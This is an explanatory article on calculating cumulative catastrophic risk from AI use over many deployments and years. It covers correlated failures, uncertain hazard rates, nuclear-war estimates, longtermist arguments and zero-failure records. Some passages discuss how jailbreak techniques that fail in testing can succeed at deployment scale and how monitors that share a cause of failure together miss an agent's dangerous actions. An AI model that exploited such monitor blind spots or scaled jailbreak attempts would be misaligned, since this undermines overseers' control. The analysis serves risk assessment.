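# Communicating cumulative catastrophic risk across many AI deployments and years

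## What cumulative risk is and how it is calculated

Cumulative risk is the probability that a failure happens at least once over a stated amount of use or span of time. It can be large even when the risk on each occasion is tiny, so it matters for any technology that people use very often or for a very long time, such as airliners, nuclear reactors and, more recently, AI systems that answer billions of messages a day.

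Small rates produce large totals at the scale of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that month, so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week. In July, OpenAI (2025) had reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 0.05% of that is roughly 1.25 million messages a day.

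These figures are rough because, as OpenAI warned, such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a good deal, and a detector sensitive enough to be useful also flags some harmless conversations. The figures also count people in distress, not mistakes by the chatbot. A bad reply to any of those messages could do harm, but estimating the number of bad replies requires knowing how often they occur. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI published only a relative change, an estimated 65% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards on self-harm and suicide. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 of those messages still drew a harmful reply, there would be about 125 harmful replies a day.

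That calculation uses most of the subject's basic terms. *Exposure* is the number of chances for a failure, counted in messages for a chatbot, flight hours for an aircraft, and reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) for a nuclear plant. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per unit of exposure, here an invented one in 10,000. The *horizon* is the period the calculation covers, here a day. The *expected number* is the average number of failures over a stated exposure, here 125, and unlike a probability it can exceed one. *Disjunctive risk* is the risk that at least one of several events happens, where any one is enough to cause the harm. Cumulative risk is the special case in which the events are repeated chances for the same failure.

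*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the similar term "accumulative" for a different kind of risk, in which harm develops through many uses and decisions without any single event that makes the process apparent. For example, an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations may reinforce a bias across many cases. Counting failures doesn't capture this harm, because each decision can look acceptable by itself. The arithmetic below is for failures that one can recognise and count.

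### The formula

The easiest way to the formula is through the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the failure rate is p, a single use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. Two uses both pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), provided that the outcome of one has no bearing on the other. On the same condition, n uses all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Either there is no failure or there is at least one, so these two probabilities sum to 1, and

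cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For two uses this works out at 2p − p². Adding the two risks together would give 2p, which is slightly too much, because the sum counts twice the case in which both uses fail. Over many uses the overcount stays small as long as repeated failures are improbable. When np is well below 1, then, plain multiplication is good enough:

cumulative risk ≈ np.

For larger values of np there is a better approximation. One can write (1 − p)^n as e^(n ln(1 − p)), where e is the constant 2.718… and ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

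cumulative risk ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

This version works whether np is small or large, as long as p is small. In it, cumulative risk depends only on the product np, so a one-in-a-thousand failure over a thousand uses carries practically the same cumulative risk as a one-in-a-million failure over a million uses.

If each use of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the cumulative risk of at least one failure over 100,000 uses is 9.5%, close to the 10% given by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. Over a million uses, multiplication gives 100%, but the true figure is 63%. The same formula works for years. A risk of 1% a year over 30 years comes to 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, while multiplication gives 30%.

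One can also calculate the failure rate needed to keep cumulative risk at a tolerable level. For small risks, this rate is the tolerable risk divided by the exposure. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a year's exposure is about 900 billion messages. To keep the chance of any failure in that year below 1%, the failure rate would have to be lower than about one in 90 trillion messages.

All this is routine in reliability engineering, which estimates how often equipment will fail and looks for ways to make it fail less. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) applied the method to language models by giving a model the same prompts many times, treating each reply as an independent trial and estimating the probability of failure per reply. One can multiply that probability by the volume of use. Broadwater calls the independence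 assumption a practical approximation and warns that correlated replies would make the error margins look narrower than they are.

The formula also appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives 1 − (1 − p)^n as a "naive model" of the risk from n AI subsystems, any one of which could cause an unacceptable outcome. The model is naive partly because developers who catch one subsystem trying to cause such an outcome will probably guard more closely against the rest.

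### Expected number and the chance of at least one failure

The expected number of failures is np at every scale. The chance of at least one failure is almost equal to np when np is small, but falls further below it as np grows, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The table shows both, along with how halving the failure rate changes the chance of at least one failure.

| Expected number (np) | Chance of at least one failure | The same chance after halving the failure rate |
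|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The gap comes from repeat failures. When np is 1, there is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The average number of failures is still one, because the cases with several failures offset the cases with none.

Even specialists can confuse the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day (n), each with a one-in-a-million probability (p) of a harmful output. A footnote sets the probability of at least one harmful output a day, 1 − (1 − p)^n, approximately equal to np, which is 1. The model would average one harmful output a day, but the approximation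 works only when np is much smaller than 1. The actual probability is 63%, so more than a third of days would have no harmful output.

When failures are frequent and each does limited damage, the expected number of failures is the useful figure. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) measured how often openly available language models make errors of different severity. The rate of errors it labels "catastrophic", meaning severe errors in an answer and not disasters in the world, ranged from about 3,000 per million queries for the best models to about 63,000 for the worst. A buyer can compare the models by their expected number of errors, which differs by a factor of about twenty, but not by the chance of at least one error, because over a million queries that is practically certain for all of them.

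The opposite is true when the first failure does irreversible damage. Later failures then add little or nothing to the loss, and in the extreme case nobody is left to suffer them. People want to know whether they will get through the whole period without the event, and the probability that they will is (1 − p)^n. If the expected number of failures triples from 1 to 3, the probability of an irreversible catastrophe rises from 63% to 95%, which is much less than a threefold increase. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for civilisational risk. An analyst who means the probability of a particular catastrophe has to define that event separately, because its probability is not interchangeable with expected loss.

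How much a safety improvement appears to help depends on the measure used. Halving the failure rate always halves the expected number of failures, np. If the failures are bad replies, this halves the harm. But if the failure is an irreversible catastrophe and np is 10, halving the rate still leaves a 99.3% chance of catastrophe, so the improvement achieves almost no reduction in risk over that period, though it will tend to postpone the event. Halving the rate removes a large part of the risk only when np is around 1 or below.

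Developers also have to find such failures in testing, with far fewer queries than the model will handle in real use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples while a model in use may process billions of queries a day. A technique for bypassing a model's safeguards could fail thousands of times in a test and still work after a million attempts by the public, which matters most if "one single failure could be catastrophic". By the formula, a test of 5,000 queries has about a 0.5% chance of turning up a one-in-a-million failure. A billion queries in a day would produce about a thousand such failures.

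### How exposure to AI failures grows

Exposure to AI failures grows with the number of interactions, copies, products, developers and years.

The growth in interactions is the easiest to see. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. It had passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In September, Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users across all of OpenAI's products. People on individual ChatGPT plans also sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. If the 0.15% share still held among a billion users, it would be 1.5 million people a week, but OpenAI's estimate was for ChatGPT alone and is now a year old.

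Google's usage has grown even faster. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens (small units of text or other data) a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold rise in two years. Tokens are an imperfect measure of exposure because longer answers use more of them even if the number of requests stays the same. Requests are a better measure, and daily requests to Google's Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in the second of those years.

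One model can also run as many copies inside many products. According to Pichai, more than 8.5 million developers build with Google's models each month. The failure rate can differ between products, since a model that drafts emails has fewer ways to do damage than the same model with access to a company's payment system. Adding up the expected number of failures for each product gives a cumulative risk of 1 − e^(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)). This formula assumes that failures are independent, but those of products built on the same model are not fully independent because the products share its defects.

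More developers bring more models, each with its own chance of a serious failure. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, had identified 33 models from a dozen developers that each took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify the most capable systems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. The risk is disjunctive, meaning that a failure of any one model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) notes that a family of models might together exceed a catastrophic risk threshold even if each model is below it. Suppose the limit is 2% and each of 20 models has an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. Every model is below the limit, but the chance that at least one of them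 causes a catastrophe is about 18%.

Cumulative risk grows with time even if the yearly risk stays constant. A risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over a decade, 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century. But AI use is also growing, so the yearly risk stays constant only if the failure rate per use falls as fast as use rises. Suppose the expected number of catastrophic failures is 0.01 in the first year, the failure rate per use stays the same and use doubles every year. Exposure over five years is then 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times the first year's, compared with five times if use stayed flat. The expected number of failures is 0.31, and the cumulative risk is 27% instead of 5%.

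## Where the simple formula misleads

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that failures are independent and that the failure rate p is known and constant. AI deployments fit none of these assumptions well. Correlation between failures usually makes the true cumulative risk lower than the formula's answer, while growing use makes it higher. Uncertainty about the failure rate can make the true risk higher or lower than the formula's answer, depending on the single value chosen for p.

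### Failures that come together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 deployments of one AI model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure during the year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. Suppose instead that the whole risk comes from one hidden flaw that all the deployments share, and there is a 1% chance that something triggers it during the year. The chance of at least one failure is then only 1%, but all 1,000 deployments would fail together. The expected number of failures is 10 in both cases.

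Real deployments fall between these extremes. Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, so an input that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. But the copies serve different users with different tools, and many of them will never receive that input.

Correlation between failures can lower or raise the risk, depending on what it takes to do harm. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that work through a task in steps, distinguishes cases where any single failure ruins the outcome from cases where harm requires every component to fail, as with a set of backups. Positive correlation lowers the risk in the first case, because it concentrates the failures on fewer occasions, and raises it in the second. The expected number of failures stays the same in both. A company should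 therefore prefer the single hidden flaw to independent failures if one failure would be irreversible, but the hidden flaw is much worse if society could cope with ten failures spread over a year and not with a thousand on one day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises this second danger for essential institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure.

Even when the correlation between failures is unknown, the chance of at least one failure can't be lower than the largest individual risk or higher than the sum of all the individual risks. For 20 AI models with a 1% risk each, the combined risk is 18% if failures are independent, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 20% if they aren't. For 1,000 deployments with the same individual risk, the range is 1% to 100%, which is too wide to help, so a useful estimate requires knowing roughly how much of the risk is shared.

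### The beta factor

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for the failure of several systems together because they share a defect or a trigger, such as a flood that reaches every backup generator in a building. They most often measure it with the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the method to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. It divides the failure rate λ of each component into two parts:

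λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

A component's failure rate, λ, is the sum of two parts: λ_ind, the rate of failures that affect that component alone, and λ_ccf, the rate of events that disable the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction λ_ccf/λ. It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the components always fail together.

Applied to the 1,000 deployments, the model gives these results.

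| β | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | practically zero | 10 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10 |

With this many deployments, the simple formula's independence assumption causes little error in the chance of at least one failure unless nearly all the risk is shared (β close to 1). But it makes any estimate of simultaneous failure far too low, since even a β of 0.1 raises that chance from practically zero to one in a thousand.

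Assuming independence causes the largest errors when safeguards are combined. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 1% of an AI agent's dangerous actions. If they miss independently, both miss one action in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both miss about 11 in 10,000. A third independent monitor of the same quality would reduce the rate to one in a million, but with the shared cause, all three still miss about 10 in 10,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, prove the same result for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If all the auditors share components with the system under audit, adding more auditors cannot push the chance of a missed fault below the chance of a shared failure.

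Developing systems separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs that share no code still fail on the same ones.

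*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta factor to three language models from different developers. Each model read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements, and a majority vote decided the answer. If all of the best model's failure probability comes from a shared cause, voting can never beat that model. In the trial, however, the errors overlapped less than chance would suggest. On substances with several hazard statements, the two weaker models failed in 7 of 69 runs and 30 of 70. If those failures were independent, both models would be expected to fail together in about three runs, which would be enough to make the vote fail in those runs. The vote failed only once. Nine substances are too few to settle how large the shared cause is, and Tunctürk and colleagues tried a range of values instead of estimating one.

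### Evidence that language models fail together

Larger tests do find that language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. In the smaller group, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that greater accuracy alone will not make models fail more independently.

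A year later, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If the models failed independently, they would almost never all fail on the same problem. The 5.2% is also about two and a half times the rate implied by the measured correlation between pairs of models. That gap is possible because groups of models with identical pairwise correlations can still differ in how often every member fails at once. The plausible range for the 5.2% is 3% to 8%, and a problem with a wrong answer key would also count as a shared failure.

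Developers often use several language models to judge other models' work, but judges that share errors offer less protection than the same number of independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Its tests varied the model family, the prompt style and the random seed used in training, and none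 of these changes eliminated the shared errors.

Models also make correlated errors in forecasting and law. Across 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

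These results all concern wrong answers in tests. Catastrophic failures may have other causes, and there is no comparable measurement of how they would correlate. But the test results do mean we can't assume by default that a second model from another company has an independent chance of catching a mistake.

### Uncertain failure rates

A flaw that may or may not exist can be described as a common cause of failures or as an unknown failure rate, which is high if the flaw exists and low if it doesn't. The arithmetic is the same either way. Even if each use of a system would be independent once the rate was known, one failure is a sign that more are likely for anyone who doesn't know the rate.

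If a catastrophe has a yearly risk of exactly 1%, its cumulative risk over a century is 63%. If the yearly risk is instead either 0% throughout the century or 2% throughout, with an even chance of each, the average is still 1%, but the cumulative risk is only 43%. This is the average of 0% and 87%, the cumulative risk at 2% a year. Doubling the yearly risk raises the cumulative risk to much less than twice 63% because some of the additional catastrophes would occur in centuries that already had one.

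The probability of survival, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of p, meaning its graph curves upwards. The average of the survival probabilities across different values of p is therefore at least as high as the survival probability at the average p. Tunctürk and colleagues use this to defend putting a single average failure probability into the formula, since doing so slightly understates a system's reliability and therefore errs on the side of caution.

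Over short horizons the difference is small. In the example above, the risk over ten years is 9.1%, compared with 9.6% if the rate is known to be 1% a year. The average rate works well as long as the expected number of failures over the period is small under every plausible rate.

The median can be far worse than the average, and in the dangerous direction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The median is 0.01%, which implies a cumulative risk of 1% over a century. The average is 0.51%, which implies 40%. The correct calculation works out the century's risk under each rate and then weights the two:

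0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 99.4% ≈ 11%

Almost all of the 11% comes from the less likely rate. Reporting only the typical or "best guess" rate therefore leaves out most of the risk, while reporting only the average rate overstates the risk nearly fourfold. Readers need to see the range of possible rates and how likely each one is.

Over thousands of years, averaging annual risks can give a very different answer from averaging survival probabilities. The Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that the rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, averaging the survival probabilities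 gives an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years, while averaging the rates first gives 0.4%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

For the same reason, a well-informed observer's estimate of the yearly risk should fall as time passes without a catastrophe, even if the true rate never changes. In the example with 0% and 2%, fifty years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the rate is 2% from 50% to 27%, and the expected yearly risk from 1% to about 0.5%.

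### Changing hazard rates

True rates do change. Use grows, developers fix old faults and introduce new ones, and governments become more or less careful. To handle this one needs the hazard rate, written h(t): the risk per unit of time at moment t, given that the failure has not yet happened. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of getting through is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together from the start to the end of a horizon T gives

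probability of no failure = e^(−H), where H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt,

so

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H).

H is the integrated hazard rate, the area under the graph of h(t). If the hazard rate is constant, H equals h × T, which gives the ordinary formula. When the risk in each year is small, H is close to the sum of the yearly risks. Cumulative risk depends only on H, so a dangerous decade followed by a calm one carries the same cumulative risk as the reverse.

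Suppose that use of an AI system triples every year while improvements halve the failure rate per use. Then the yearly risk rises by half every year, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. If it starts at 0.1%, it reaches 3.8% in the tenth year, and the cumulative risk over the decade is about 11%, compared with 1% if the yearly risk had stayed at 0.1%. By then the developer could truthfully say that each use was 512 times safer than at the start, but use would have grown almost 20,000-fold. To keep the yearly risk constant, the failure rate per use would have to fall by two-thirds every year.

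Cumulative risk can level off below 100% even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. This happens when the yearly risks shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds some fixed limit. Each case in the next table starts with a 1% risk in the first year.

| Yearly risk after the first year | Cumulative risk over a century | Cumulative risk for all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
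| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 20% of its value each year | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5.1% | 100% |

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, the eventual probability of war is below 1 whatever the starting risk. The probability goes to 1 if the risk does not fall, or if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

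The last row of the table shows why "eventually certain" can mislead. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the cumulative risk would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%, vastly longer than the age of the universe. A risk that levels off at 63% is far more worrying for anyone alive now.

### Hellman and the risk of nuclear war

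The cryptographer Martin Hellman began applying this kind of reasoning to nuclear deterrence in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he compared deterrence to Russian roulette with a many-chambered revolver, where every small war, false alarm and stray missile is a pull of the trigger. Adding chambers delays the player's death but can't prevent it. Over a century, Hellman wrote, the small probabilities make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

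That conclusion needs a fairly high rate. For the cumulative risk to reach 99% in a century, the yearly risk has to be about 4.5%. In a later estimate, from 2008, Hellman put the risk from just one way in which deterrence could fail at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman put the total risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year. No such war has ever happened, so Hellman looked for rates that are clearly too high or too low. A rate of 10% a year is too high, because the chance of getting through the 66 years of nuclear deterrence up to that point would have been about one in 1,000. Hellman argued that 0.1% is too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for roughly a thousand years before such a war. Those 66 years had included one crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, so a thousand years would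 bring about 15, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. The 1% figure lies midway between the two bounds on a scale of powers of ten, and Hellman takes it to cover anything from a third of a percent to 3%. For a child with a life expectancy of 85 years, those two rates mean a lifetime risk of 25% and 92% respectively.

Some critics reject the whole exercise because, they say, nobody can put a number on an event that has never happened. Others, including the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, prefer qualitative analysis. Hellman replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that we can't distinguish a risk of 1% a year from 2%, but we can still put upper and lower limits on the risk. At 1% a day, war would be almost certain within a year. A risk of one in a million a year would mean that deterrence could work for about a million years.

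Those extremes are easy to accept, but the narrower bounds depend heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. One such crisis every 66 years would then contribute 0.5% to 0.8% a year, close to Hellman's estimate. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. At the same rate of crises, that gives 0.015% a year, well under Hellman's lower bound, though smaller crises would add something. Hellman supports the higher figures by pointing out that American officials did not know at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons.

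Another objection is that the formula assumes a constant rate. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that coin flips are a misleading comparison because people learn. He wrote that the probability of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been higher in 1962. He also recalled that the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty.

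Hellman does not believe that the risk is constant, and estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk of those 66 years. The argument for using a constant rate is that nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come, so an average is the best guide to the future. That is reasonable for the next year or decade, but using the same rate for a century means predicting that governments will, on balance, become neither safer nor more reckless.

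The arithmetic can account for learning after a crisis, because the hazard rate is already conditional on what has happened so far, so one can enter a lower figure for 1963. But Nye's objection does defeat the step from "the risk is never zero" to "war is inevitable". As *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states, that step holds only if the yearly likelihood is "nondecreasing".

Nye ended his article with a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the year before, the cumulative risk for all time is 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk falls by 20% every year. After twenty years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 9,000 and still falling. If governments cut the risk by only 1% of its value each year, the cumulative risk would be 63%. Nye offers no evidence that the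 risk is falling at anything like Garwin's rate, and he treats Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a reminder that the danger persists.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accuses writers on the subject of switching too easily between risk per period and cumulative risk. His main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives in all. A reduction in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, sounds tiny, but it would then save 10^8 lives in expectation.

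Thorstad replies that the reduction is tiny only as a change in cumulative risk. If each of the ten million centuries in a billion years carries the same risk r, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this to reach even 10^−8, the risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Estimates of this century's risk are often between 15% and 20%; the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six. Measured by risk per century, which is what matters for policy, the "tiny" reduction would mean making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than this one. People alive today can't do that, though they may be able to influence the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it.

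The same mistake affects estimates of cost. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. On their most favourable model, the cost was between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad first added background risk from other causes, bringing the total risk to 20% a century and the cost to between $50 and $200. That still assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk in every future century. When Thorstad limited the reduction to this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000.

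Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's statement is not strictly false, and the calculation against it has a weakness too, because it assumes that the risk is the same in every century. The disagreement is about q, the probability of surviving all later centuries if we survive this one. The probability of surviving a billion years is the probability of surviving this century multiplied by q. If q is 5%, lowering this century's risk by 2 in 10 million is enough to produce Bostrom's reduction of 10^−8. If every later century carries a 1% risk, q is so close to zero that nothing anyone does now could produce that reduction.

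*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows that if the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth only f times the value of one century of human life, whether the risk is high or low. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one additional century. When the risk is high, surviving this century adds little expected future, because the following centuries are just as dangerous.

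People who think the benefit is much larger usually reply that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the technology to destroy itself and either learns to control it or perishes. On this view, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad accepts that this could rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

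Both conditions are hard to meet, as Thorstad's formula shows. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20% forever. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the benefit falls to about three centuries, because humanity would have only a 1% chance of surviving it. If the period lasts only two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the benefit is about 1.6 centuries. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

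*Extinction risk and longtermism* responds by distinguishing "state risks", which persist for as long as people are exposed to them, from "transition risks", which people face once. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, since a world that came through it safely might not face the same danger again. Applying a yearly rate to such a risk for centuries would exaggerate the total. The essay agrees with Thorstad that removing some risks for a while is not enough, because the others would still add up. But it suggests that a benign superintelligence or settlement in space might keep all risks low permanently, and it puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

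If that is right, Thorstad's "probably false" is too weak to support a modest conclusion. Uncertainty about future risk can be handled like an uncertain failure rate, by working out the result under each possibility and weighting the results by probability. With a 5% chance of the two-century time of perils and a 95% chance that risk stays at 20% for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about eight centuries, or about 80 times the benefit under constant risk. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the 5% chance, and that figure has little support. When a reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, the essay's author called it a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the benefit would be about nine-tenths of a century.

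## What a record without failures can show

The worst kinds of failure have often not happened yet, so the only operating evidence about their rate is the number of uses without one. That number puts an upper limit on the rate, but the limit is often too high to be reassuring about all the use still to come.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has got through n independent uses without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). The higher the rate, the less likely the record, and at some rate its chance falls to 5%:

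e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n uses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so the test is compatible with up to 300 failures in a million uses. If the true rate were at that limit, another 10,000 uses would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

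The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%. The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the uses are independent. Ten thousand slight variations on one prompt provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent trials.

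To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a failure over the next N uses is at most 1%, a company has to show that the failure rate is below 0.01/N. Under the rule, that takes 300N uses without a failure. For one year of use, the company would need 300 years without a failure at the same volume.

### The chance that a clean record continues

The upper limit is a pessimistic figure, and for planning it is more useful to know how likely the clean record is to continue. That requires a prior, meaning a judgement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean uses, each rate has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the next m uses are also clean is

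∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) ≈ n/(n + m).

After n uses without failure, the chance of getting through the next n without failure is about one half, and the chance of getting through the next 10n is about 1/11, or 9%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the same result for running time. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t).

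So if a product has one clean year and its use then grows tenfold, there is a 91% chance of at least one failure in the second year. If use doubles every year, each year's use roughly equals all earlier use combined, so even after ten clean years the chance of a clean eleventh year is only about 50%. If use stayed constant, that chance would be 91%.

The uniform prior tends to understate the reliability of good systems because, before the test, it assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to a failure rate below one in a million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates. Under it, the chance of continued success is roughly the square root of n/(n + m).

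| Next period's use, compared with the clean record | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Chance of no failure, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 50% | 71% |
| Ten times | 9% | 30% |
| A hundred times | 1% | 10% |

The choice of prior matters, but neither prior makes a short record good evidence about a much longer future. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about their own prior. People can disagree about how to represent ignorance, they say, but the gap they were worried about was several orders of magnitude.

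### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

That gap was between the reliability that safety-critical software needed and the reliability that anyone could demonstrate. The most quoted requirement, for airliners, was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, someone with no other information would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. In another of their examples, a system must have even odds of surviving a million hours but is tested for only a thousand. The test adds almost nothing to an assessor's confidence, so an assessor who accepts the system must have believed it was reliable from the start.

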